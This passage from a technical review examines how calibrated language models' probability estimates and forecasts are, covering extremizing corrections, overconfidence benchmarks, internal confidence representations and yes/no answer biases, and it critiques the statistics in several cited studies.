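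### Why extremizing can help a model that doesn't hedge

The main quantitative evidence is a comparison of corrections on the same 498 questions. The simple average of ten forecasts, uncorrected, scored 0.1140.

| Correction | Multiplier fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing the average log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
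| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column of scores, the team fitted each correction on all questions but one and tested it on the one left out. For the last column, they fitted it on Halawi and colleagues' dataset. With that fit, Platt scaling kept a little over half of the gain from the fixed √3. Some of the gain from √3 may come from the supervisor, because 0.1076 is also the full system's score and the supervisor alone had already lowered the average from 0.1140 to 0.1125.

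All of these corrections lowered the score, so the combined forecasts were probably too close to 50% on these questions. This doesn't show that o3 hedges, because Alur and colleagues corrected averages, and an average can be too close to 50% even if none of the forecasts in it are. They cite *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, a 2014 paper by Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues that explains why.

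One reason is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that multiplies the odds by 1.5. Both correctly say 60%. Someone with both clues would have odds of 2.25 to 1 and say 69%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 60%. Doubling the log odds of that average gives 69%. The o3 agents ran separate searches, so they too could have read different articles.

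The other reason is that a probability far from 50% has more room for error on the side nearer 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and two forecasts miss by the same distance in log-odds, one at about 98% and the other at 67%. Their log-odds average to the equivalent of 90%, but their probabilities average to only 82%. Multiplying the log-odds of that 82% by about 1.4 would bring it back to roughly 90%. Taking the median of many forecasts avoids the problem, though it doesn't recover information that was spread across forecasters.

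The value √3 comes from a theoretical paper on combining experts' forecasts (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) and is not an estimate of how much language models hedge.

Human forecasts needed almost the same correction. When Alur and colleagues tried different multipliers on the superforecasters' forecasts, 1.72 gave the best score. The shape of the probability scale can't explain much of this, because the superforecasters' number for each question was a median of about eight people's forecasts. Pooled information could explain it, as could caution by individual forecasters. The questions could also explain it, since many resolved in the same few weeks. If events in those weeks mostly went the way forecasters expected, extremizing would have helped every reasonable forecaster.

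Prediction markets show the same error without any language model involved. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found an average slope of 1.45 for political questions on Polymarket and 1.06 for sports. On Kalshi, sports prices had slopes between 0.90 and 1.10 in the last two days, but a slope of 1.74 when the outcome was more than a month away. The slope can therefore depend on the subject and the time horizon.

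The best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which is one sign that o3's forecasts needed more correction than the human ones. Ten runs of one model should have more information in common than eight people do, so pooling alone would suggest a smaller multiplier for the model than for the people. But the estimate is imprecise, because replacing the fixed √3 with fitted values improved the score by only 0.0005, so a wide range of multipliers works about equally well.

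Extremizing can also hide a level error, because slope and level are hard to separate when most forecasts are on one side of 50%. That is likely in forecasting, where most questions resolve "no". *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus' analysis of a 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions did so. Suppose most of a model's forecasts are around 30% and those events happen 20% of the time. A slope of 1.64 with b at 0 corrects this, but so does a slope of 1 with b at −0.54. The fixed √3 correction has no b, so it may improve the score only because the forecasts were too high.

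### The same multiplier on GPT-5.1

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) again tested multiplying the log-odds by √3, as a baseline for a method that trains a model to reconcile related forecasts. They gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Prediction markets supplied 243 of the questions and data series supplied 1,344, and the two groups counted equally in the score. The multiplication raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse.

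The correction also made the model's answers less consistent, raising the average squared error on the complement test by 61%. Extremizing widens many such inconsistencies. For example, if a model gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite, the two sum to 110% before the correction and about 117% after it.

The paper refers to an "ensemble mean" when describing the test, but 0.1517 is the score it gives for single runs. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417. The researchers therefore seem to have applied √3 to single forecasts, which makes this a better test of the model itself than averaged forecasts would be. The result suggests that GPT-5.1 doesn't hedge by anything close to √3, but it could still hedge mildly. If the ideal multiplier were 1.2, for example, √3 would overshoot it and make the score worse.

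The result is more informative because the prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which should have made GPT-5.1 more cautious if it had any effect. But the model, search tool, prompt and questions had all changed since the o3 test, so the switch from averages to single runs is only one possible explanation for the different result.

Other studies have found the opposite of hedging. A 2025 test by Nel, cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found that frontier models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also describes overconfidence on prediction markets.

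### Separating caution, noise and averaging

Random variation between runs may also explain why some estimates look hedged. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), asked models to judge the same events repeatedly. They found that the answers varied most for events judged moderately likely and least near the ends of the scale, as people's answers do. They explained the models' incoherent judgments with a theory that people estimate probabilities from a small number of mental samples.

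Noise in forecasts can look like hedging or overconfidence, depending on how the forecasts are grouped. Among events for which the evidence supports 95%, errors have more room to go down than up, so the average forecast is below 95%, which looks like hedging. Among forecasts of 95%, some are that high only because of an upward error, so fewer than 95% of the events happen, which looks like overconfidence. Reliability diagrams and Platt scaling group by forecast, so noise makes single forecasts look overconfident by those measures.

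A simple model shows how large the effect is. Let s² be the variance, across questions, of the log-odds that the evidence supports, and let v be the variance of the random error in one run. If both are roughly normal, the slope for single runs is about

a = s² / (s² + v)

Averaging the log-odds of n runs replaces v with v/n, so the slope rises toward 1 but not past it.

The published Brier scores give a rough value for v. A single run's expected squared error is that of the model's long-run average forecast plus the variance between runs. Averaging ten runs leaves a tenth of that variance, so it reduces the expected error by 0.9 times the variance. For GPT-5.1, the improvement was 0.0100, which means single runs typically fell about 10 percentage points from the model's own average. For o3, the same calculation gives 7 or 8 points, depending on which of Alur and colleagues' two single-run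 scores is used (0.1182 or 0.1199).

At a forecast of 30%, 10 points is about 0.5 in log-odds. If the log-odds that the evidence supports have a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions, the slope is 0.90 for single runs and 0.99 for the average of ten. So noise should make GPT-5.1's single forecasts slightly overconfident, and averaging should remove nearly all of that overconfidence. This effect helps reconcile the two √3 tests, but it is too small to do so alone.

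The three explanations lead to different predictions for the slope:

| Explanation | Single run | Mean of ten runs | Median of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution learned in post-training | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Noise between runs | below 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Averaging runs with different information | about 1 | above 1 | above 1 |

Very large noise would also push the slope for the mean above 1, because of the shape of the probability scale, but it would leave the slope for the median near 1. The o3 results show little sign of this effect. The median of ten forecasts scored 0.1138, nearly the same as the mean's 0.1140. Extremizing the average log-odds, which largely avoids the problem, still lowered the score to 0.1085. The remaining explanations for the o3 result are learned caution, different information in each run, and the particular questions. The GPT-5.1 result is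 evidence against strong caution being a general trait of post-trained models, though o3 may have been more cautious than GPT-5.1.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling improved tournament bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. That is more than twice the gain in the AIA Forecaster test, but the collection doesn't give the slope, so the correction could have moved the forecasts either toward 50% or away from it. Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts per question and submit a combination of them. A slope above 1 for those bots would raise the same doubts about averaging.

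Some successful bot builders do the opposite of extremizing at the ends of the scale. A survey covered in *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 47% of the builders of the top 15 prize-winning bots set upper and lower limits on their forecasts, compared with 29% in the bottom half of the winners. One reason to set limits is that Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. For example, the √3 correction turns 97% into 99.8%. If the event does not happen, the correction raises the Brier score from 0.94 to just under 1, but it raises the logarithmic penalty from 3.5 to 6.0.

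A direct test would fit both a and b to single runs, to their mean and to their median, all on the same questions. Yuan and colleagues already have ten runs of GPT-5.1 for each question. If the slope is near 1 for single runs but well above 1 for the mean and median, averaging is the cause. If it is also above 1 for single runs, the model itself is too cautious on those questions, and comparing it with its version from before post-training would show whether post-training caused the caution.

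## Too much certainty in answers and forecasts

The best-documented error in language models' probability estimates is overconfidence in their own answers. It is less clear whether their forecasts of real events are overconfident too.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5. The average ECE was 0.52 for GPT-3 and 0.18 for GPT-4. ECE can fall this way because a model gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence never changes. When GPT-4 worked step by step through a set of school maths problems, it gave 100% confidence to every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its ECE was only 0.064, although its confidence did not distinguish right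 answers from wrong ones.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested two measures of confidence in models post-trained on human feedback: the probability a model stated and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Stated confidence usually had the smaller expected calibration error (ECE). For GPT-4 on trivia questions, the ECE was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with sampling. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, stated confidence still had an ECE of 0.350. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced that to 0.198.

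Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some required a long calculation or recalling the exact word at a given point in a well-known book. Others had nearly unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models had to give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct, and were told that 25 meant a random guess.

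Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which the benchmark uses as its baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse and are in the last five rows of this table. The final column shows the score each model would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
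|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

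The baseline is harder to beat than it looks. A random guess is usually wrong, which makes its outcome easy to predict, and the Brier score is lower for such outcomes. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. The final column is therefore a fairer comparison. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is far too confident, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gain nothing from varying their confidence, and the other two do slightly better than they would by always giving the same confidence.

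Many recent models are overconfident in their own answers, but not all are. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was most overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, with average confidence below its accuracy in all four categories. Part of this underconfidence came from the supposedly unknowable questions, where the strongest models gave 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

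### Debates that both sides expect to win

A debate has exactly one winner, so the two sides' chances of winning must average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to measure overconfidence without an answer key. They ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, each side privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which the models wrote without seeing the other side's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the final speeches.

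In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up estimating their chance of winning at 75% or higher. Both sides can reasonably give estimates above 50% in a single debate if each has information the other lacks, but this can't justify an average above 50% across all debates.

Differences in ability don't explain the result. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another version, the prompt stated that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Starting confidence in that version varied by model, with GPT-4o-mini at 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%.

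These figures are harder to interpret because the prompt called the number a bet and told models to think of it as a dollar amount. Someone who sees a 55% chance of winning might reasonably stake $80, so a high bet need not mean a high probability. But when models were told their odds, their bets started near 50, which suggests that they treated the number at least partly as a probability. People make a similar error. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

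### Overconfident forecasts on KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests five models' forecasts of real events with KalshiBench, a benchmark built from questions on the prediction market Kalshi. The 300 test questions resolved in October and November 2025, after all five models' training cutoffs, and 40% resolved "yes".

Each model received only the question and its description, including the resolution criteria. It had to return three fields: its reasoning, a "yes" or "no" answer, and a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". The prompt also included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that means.

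Nel reports an ECE between 0.120 and 0.395. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than a constant forecast at the base rate (0.241). But the numbers in the third field had different meanings for different models. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It was apparently giving its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so "no" with a 95 meant a 5% chance of the event, but the scoring treated it as a 95% chance.

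Measuring confidence in the chosen side avoids most of this problem. Nel's published averages already do so, and they are enough to estimate a corrected Brier score. If c is the confidence in the chosen answer, then

Brier = average of c² − 2 × accuracy × average c on correct answers + accuracy

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Published ECE | Published Brier score | Corrected Brier score (approximate) |
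|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 0.120 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 0.284 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 0.298 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

With the correction, DeepSeek-V3.2 also beats the base rate and Kimi-K2 roughly matches it. All five models are still overconfident, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The error is largest at high confidence. When GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, 27.7% of its answers were wrong.

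Nel also concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 had the highest ECE. But after the correction, GPT-5.2's gap between confidence and accuracy is slightly smaller than Qwen3-235B's. On ConfidenceBench, however, GPT-5 had better Brier scores at standard and high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than at low effort (0.141).

Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the third field as the prompt asked, so its forecasts can be placed on the log-odds line. A fit to the published bins gives a slope of about 0.5 and a level of about −0.3, so a forecast of 90% corresponds to a real frequency of about 68%, and a forecast of 10% to about 21%. The model gave a number of 50 or more with at least 14 of its "no" answers, and some of those may have been misreadings too. Even if its 14 most confident misses on the "yes" side were all misreadings, the slope would rise only to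 about 0.8.

This is overconfidence on event forecasts, the opposite of the hedging that Alur and colleagues reported for o3. Their √3 multiplier would have made Claude's forecasts worse. But the o3 agents searched the news, and Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten runs, whereas the KalshiBench models had no search tool and answered each question once.

Random variation between runs lowers the slope of single forecasts, but probably not this far. The earlier estimate of the slope for GPT-5.1 was 0.90, and a slope of 0.5 would require errors that vary as much as the evidence. The lack of current news could produce errors that large if the models treated outdated information as current. Running the same model on these questions with and without search would test this explanation.

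### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

A model might be overconfident because it has no information about its own accuracy, or because its stated confidence doesn't reflect the information it has. Experiments on small open models support the second explanation. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Google's Gemma 3 4B trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right.

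Cacioli then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's internal activations which answers were correct. The probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 80.5% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the model's stated confidence and 50% for chance.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared how Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B represent their stated confidence and their actual success rate. They looked for directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of activations that track some quantity. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction tracked how often the model solved a problem over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, and another tracked its stated confidence. In every layer, the cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

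A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, because even random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The sets were 76 to 80 degrees apart on average, about the same as random sets (79 degrees). This makes it more likely that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence mostly separately.

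Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship between the directions depends on the prompt. With a different method for finding the directions, they measured a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, and as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem. They attribute the change to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asked for the confidence first, and they read the activations before the model had written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem seems to have caused the change, rather than the reasoning itself.

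The confidence direction affects the confidence a model states. On competition maths problems, adding a multiple of the direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting one lowered it to 18%. Miao and Ungar then chose the amount separately for each problem so that the stated confidence would match a probe's estimate of accuracy. The ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The information for this improvement came from the probe's estimates, which a system could also report directly.

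Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that raise stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that the models had answered incorrectly, replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the correct one, and kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high confidence numbers. They then traced the difference to connections between components. On two sets of factual questions, removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones. The most important components were in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across datasets.

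These components seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, and they don't detect whether the answer is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the original answer with a different wrong one reduced the preference for high numbers almost as much as replacing it with the correct one. This fits other evidence that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Because Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the correct answer reduced confidence, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

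Zhao and colleagues also weakened the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the best setting reduced the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. When they repeated this on Qwen2.5-7B, the ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. The reductions were smaller on multiple-choice questions, from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama-3.2-3B.

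A lower ECE didn't always mean more useful confidence. For Llama on the trivia questions, a milder setting had a higher ECE than the setting with the lowest ECE (0.063 against 0.020) but a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger setting brought confidence closer to average accuracy but removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the answers, had a lower ECE than either of the paper's interventions in all four comparisons, so the interventions are more useful for explaining overconfidence than for correcting it.

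Training can make stated confidence more informative, but it can also replace one error with another. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned experiment failed because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained almost no low confidences. When Cacioli included those questions, stated confidence ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 77.4% of the time, up from 55.4%.

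However, the retrained model gave almost no confidences other than 95% and 5%. Its answers at 95% were correct 77% of the time, and those at 5% were correct 22% of the time. The log-odds line through these two points has a slope of about 0.4 and almost no level error. The model's confidences, nearly all too high before the training, were now too extreme in both directions. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

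### Token probabilities when the prompt gives the odds

Token probabilities can be too extreme even when the prompt contains everything needed to work out the right ones. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) measured the probabilities that 12 models gave to possible next words in short texts. One text described someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. "Red" should have had a probability of 50.3% as the next word, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

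The paper measured how far each model's probabilities were from the correct ones, with 0 as a perfect match. On the marble problems, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.40, and the best model, GPT-3.5, had 0.30. Dividing the probability at random would have given 0.27, and always putting 70% on the more numerous colour would have given 0.15. GPT-4o mainly erred by concentrating the probability too much. The correct probabilities had an average uncertainty of 0.81 bits, while GPT-4o's had about 0.20. The open models spread their probability more widely before instruction tuning.

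Some models also favoured a colour or a position in the text. When purple was mentioned before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of the probability on purple in all 100 problems, whichever colour had more marbles. When white came first, it almost always favoured the more numerous colour. A near-certain token probability can therefore come from word order rather than from misjudging the odds.

Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, reports similar results for newer models on 10,000 new problems each. GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off always favoured the more numerous colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the first colour mentioned.

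Lovering and colleagues had instructed the post-trained models to match the numbers in the text, but the models' probabilities still didn't. Putting nearly all the probability on red would have been sensible if the task had been to name the likelier colour. The tests show that token probabilities, like repeated sampling, can turn a slight edge into near certainty. They don't show what percentage the models would have given if asked, and GPT-4o might well have written "50%".

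## A lean toward "yes" and high probabilities

Forecasts can also be too high whether they are near 50% or far from it. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, reported this error in twelve language models and called it acquiescence bias, after the tendency of survey respondents to agree. Their 31 questions are too few to establish it. Studies of whether models pick the word "yes" or "no" find leans in both directions, some of them caused by the design of the test.

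### Twelve models and 31 questions

The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew 925 human forecasters. They included whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year and whether George Weah would win re-election in Liberia. Within 48 hours of each question opening, the team put it to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-70B. They gave each model the background and resolution rules, told it to reason like a superforecaster and asked for a number from 0 to 100. Each model answered three times, and only three of the twelve could search the internet.

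After excluding refusals and technical failures, Schoenegger and colleagues had 1,007 forecasts. The mean forecast was 57.35% and the median 60%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved "yes". They suggest that this is a machine equivalent of acquiescence. They also call the models overconfident, meaning that the forecasts were too high. They keep the claim in the abstract of the version published in *Science Advances* in November 2024, where they describe the bias as human-like.

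The preprint's significance test contains an error. It reports t = 86.20 for the difference between the mean forecast and 50%, but the published mean and standard deviation (20.93) give a standard error of 0.66 points and a t of about 11. A test against 0.5 gives 86.2, while a test against zero gives 87, so the forecasts were probably in percentages and the threshold was a proportion.

Even a t of 11 is too high, because the test treats all 1,007 forecasts as independent. There are about 32 forecasts per question, many of them repeat runs of the same model. If every forecast on a question were identical, there would be only 31 independent observations, and t would fall to just under 2. The right value is somewhere between that and 11.

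A bigger problem is that the average forecast of 57% should be compared with the 45% of questions that resolved "yes", not with 50%, because an average forecast of 57% is correct if 57% of the events happen. The gap is therefore 12 points. With 31 questions, the share that resolves "yes" has a standard error of about 9 points, so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. The forecasts implied about 18 "yes" outcomes, and there were 14. If the forecasts had been right on average, a count that low would occur by chance about one time in eight. Such a result is more likely when outcomes are related, and at least eight of the questions concerned the war in Gaza or its effects elsewhere.

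The calibration figures are also inconclusive. The reliability term for the models' combined forecasts was 0.041, but a perfectly calibrated crowd would score about 0.035 on average with 31 forecasts spread over five bins, because chance alone adds about 0.007 for each bin that contains a forecast.

Even if the gap is real, it wouldn't show a preference for "yes", because a forecaster who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have been 5 points too high on these questions. Many of the questions were about whether something would change within weeks, such as whether Yahya Sinwar would stop leading Hamas in Gaza before 2024. A model without current news could easily overestimate the chance of such changes.

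The models may also have sometimes reported their confidence in "no" rather than the probability of "yes", as GPT-5.2 apparently often did on KalshiBench. If one forecast in eight here was a 20% chance written as 80%, this alone would raise the average by 7.5 points. The team recorded the models' written reasoning, which could show whether this happened.

Reversed questions would have helped most. Asking each model separately whether Sinwar would still lead Hamas in Gaza at the end of 2023 would have provided a complement test unaffected by the 9-point standard error.

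Schoenegger and colleagues argue that taking the median across models counteracts the bias, because the combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, close to the human crowd's 0.19. A median can cancel errors that differ between models, but not an error they share. If every forecast were 12 points too high, the Brier score would rise by only about 0.015, so the combined forecasts could score well and still be biased.

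### Agreement in surveys

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10% in human surveys. One explanation is that respondents don't like to contradict a questionnaire that seems authoritative. The usual test compares a neutral question ("Is the weather good or bad?") with one that proposes an answer ("Is the weather good?").

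Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, ran this kind of test on nine models, using opinion questions from the Pew Research Center. They wrote 2,578 question pairs covering five human biases and three kinds of misspelling, 176 of them about acquiescence. For these, they turned a choice between two options into a question that suggested the first, such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?" They sampled 50 answers to each version.

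They conclude that, overall, models mostly don't reproduce human response biases. But on acquiescence, six of the nine models moved significantly toward the suggested answer, by 2 to 19 percentage points. Only one, the base version of Llama 2 13B, moved significantly away from it, by 12 points.

Some of these shifts are hard to interpret because misspellings had larger effects. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved 6 points toward "yes" with the suggestive wording, but misspelling the original questions moved its answers by 12 to 29 points. The evidence is stronger for the three models with 70 billion parameters. They moved toward "yes" by 7, 11 and 19 points, and misspellings did not significantly change their answers to these questions.

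The phrase "wouldn't you agree" is also a problem. Braun points out that it is not always clear whether answering "yes" means agreement. The phrase also signals which answer the questioner expects, and a model that responds to that signal will not necessarily favour "yes" when simply asked "Will this happen?"

### The reported lean toward "no"

Braun tested five models with plainer wording on 7,595 items, mostly legal clauses, in English, German and Polish. Each item came in five versions, for a total of 37,975 questions. One version offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four asked for "yes" or "no": "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that…?", "Don't you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?"

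Braun concludes that in English, the models lean toward "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The English result depends on comparing the yes-or-no versions with the neutral version, in which the models chose the first option far too often. The correct answer to the plain question was "yes" for 49.5% of the English items, which is a better standard. These percentages come from Braun's published counts for English:

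| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to plain question | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | Sum of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

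On the plain question, two models answered "yes" too often and three too rarely. Nearly all of the shortfall for those three comes from one task, deciding whether a contract clause caps a party's liability. Half of the 1,246 clauses did cap it, but GPT-4o answered "yes" to only 214 of them. On the other six English tasks combined, it answered "yes" 1,035 times when the correct number was 1,056, and the other two models came equally close. The shortfall looks like the result of a narrow reading of "cap on liability" rather than a preference for the word "no".

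The last column works like a complement test, since a consistent model's shares for "agree" and "disagree" should add up to 100%. For four of the five models they add up to 120% or more, which suggests a lean toward "yes", the opposite of the published conclusion. Confusion about the word "disagree" could account for part of the excess.

The paper is inconsistent about the "disagree" counts. The text defines positive answers to that question as "no", but the main table lists the same counts as "yes". The table is more plausible, because under the text's definition GPT-4o would have been wrong on 93% of the items in a task where it was right on 93% when asked "Do you agree?"

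### Logic questions with known answers

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on simple inferences about words such as "probably" and "might". A typical item states that Savir is probably going to be at a party, then asks, "Is it true that Savir might be at the party?" A second version asks, "Is it false that…?", which reverses the correct answer. The models answered at once, with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The paper defines bias as accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus accuracy on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1.

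Fifteen of the 29 models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no". The direction varied even within the Qwen 3 family, where the bias was +0.84 at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Only nine models beat chance both when "yes" was correct and when "no" was. Seven of those nine leaned toward "no", including Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) and GPT-OSS-120B (−0.32).

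The lean toward "no" in the strongest models may come largely from the answer key. One invalid inference concludes from "Savir might be at the party" that "it is probable that Savir will be at the party". When the question is "Is it false that it is probable…?", Hasan and colleagues count "yes" as correct. But "might" leaves open whether his attendance is probable, so "no" is a defensible answer whether the question asks if the conclusion is true or if it is false.

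The results for Gemma 4 31B fit this explanation. Its accuracy was 1.00 when asked whether the conclusion was valid or invalid, a wording for which the answer key is correct, and 0.85 when asked whether the conclusion was true or false. A model that answered "no" to every disputed item and got everything else right would score about 0.87.

Leaving out the negated questions removes the problem. On the remaining questions, four of the nine strongest models lean toward "yes" by 0.20 to 0.36, three are within about 0.02 of zero, and the two GPT-OSS models lean toward "no" by 0.08 and 0.16. The weaker models still lean strongly in both directions.

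Opus 4.7 said "yes" to 10% of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" and to 66% of the same questions with "not correct" or "not valid". Its accuracy on the second wording was 21%, far below chance. This suggests that it consistently read the questions as people would in conversation, where "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually invites the listener to confirm that he will. The "wouldn't you agree" questions used by Tjuatja and colleagues also invite confirmation.

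Some models also lean toward "no" on moral questions. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's and models' answers to moral dilemmas with reversed wordings. According to the news site 404 Media, the paired questions asked whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to do it, and the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 in four models. According to the paper's abstract, all the models except GPT-4o tended toward "no". Because these questions are about blame, reluctance to condemn could contribute to the lean, along with any preference for the word "no".

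### Choosing a word and writing a percentage

None of these studies of answer words asked for a percentage, and a model can lean in its answer words without leaning in its percentages, or the reverse. A model that always names the more likely answer will say "no" to every event below 50%, and its percentages can still be correct. If a model's percentages are all 12 points too high, its answer changes from "no" to "yes" only for events it would otherwise have put between 38% and 50%.

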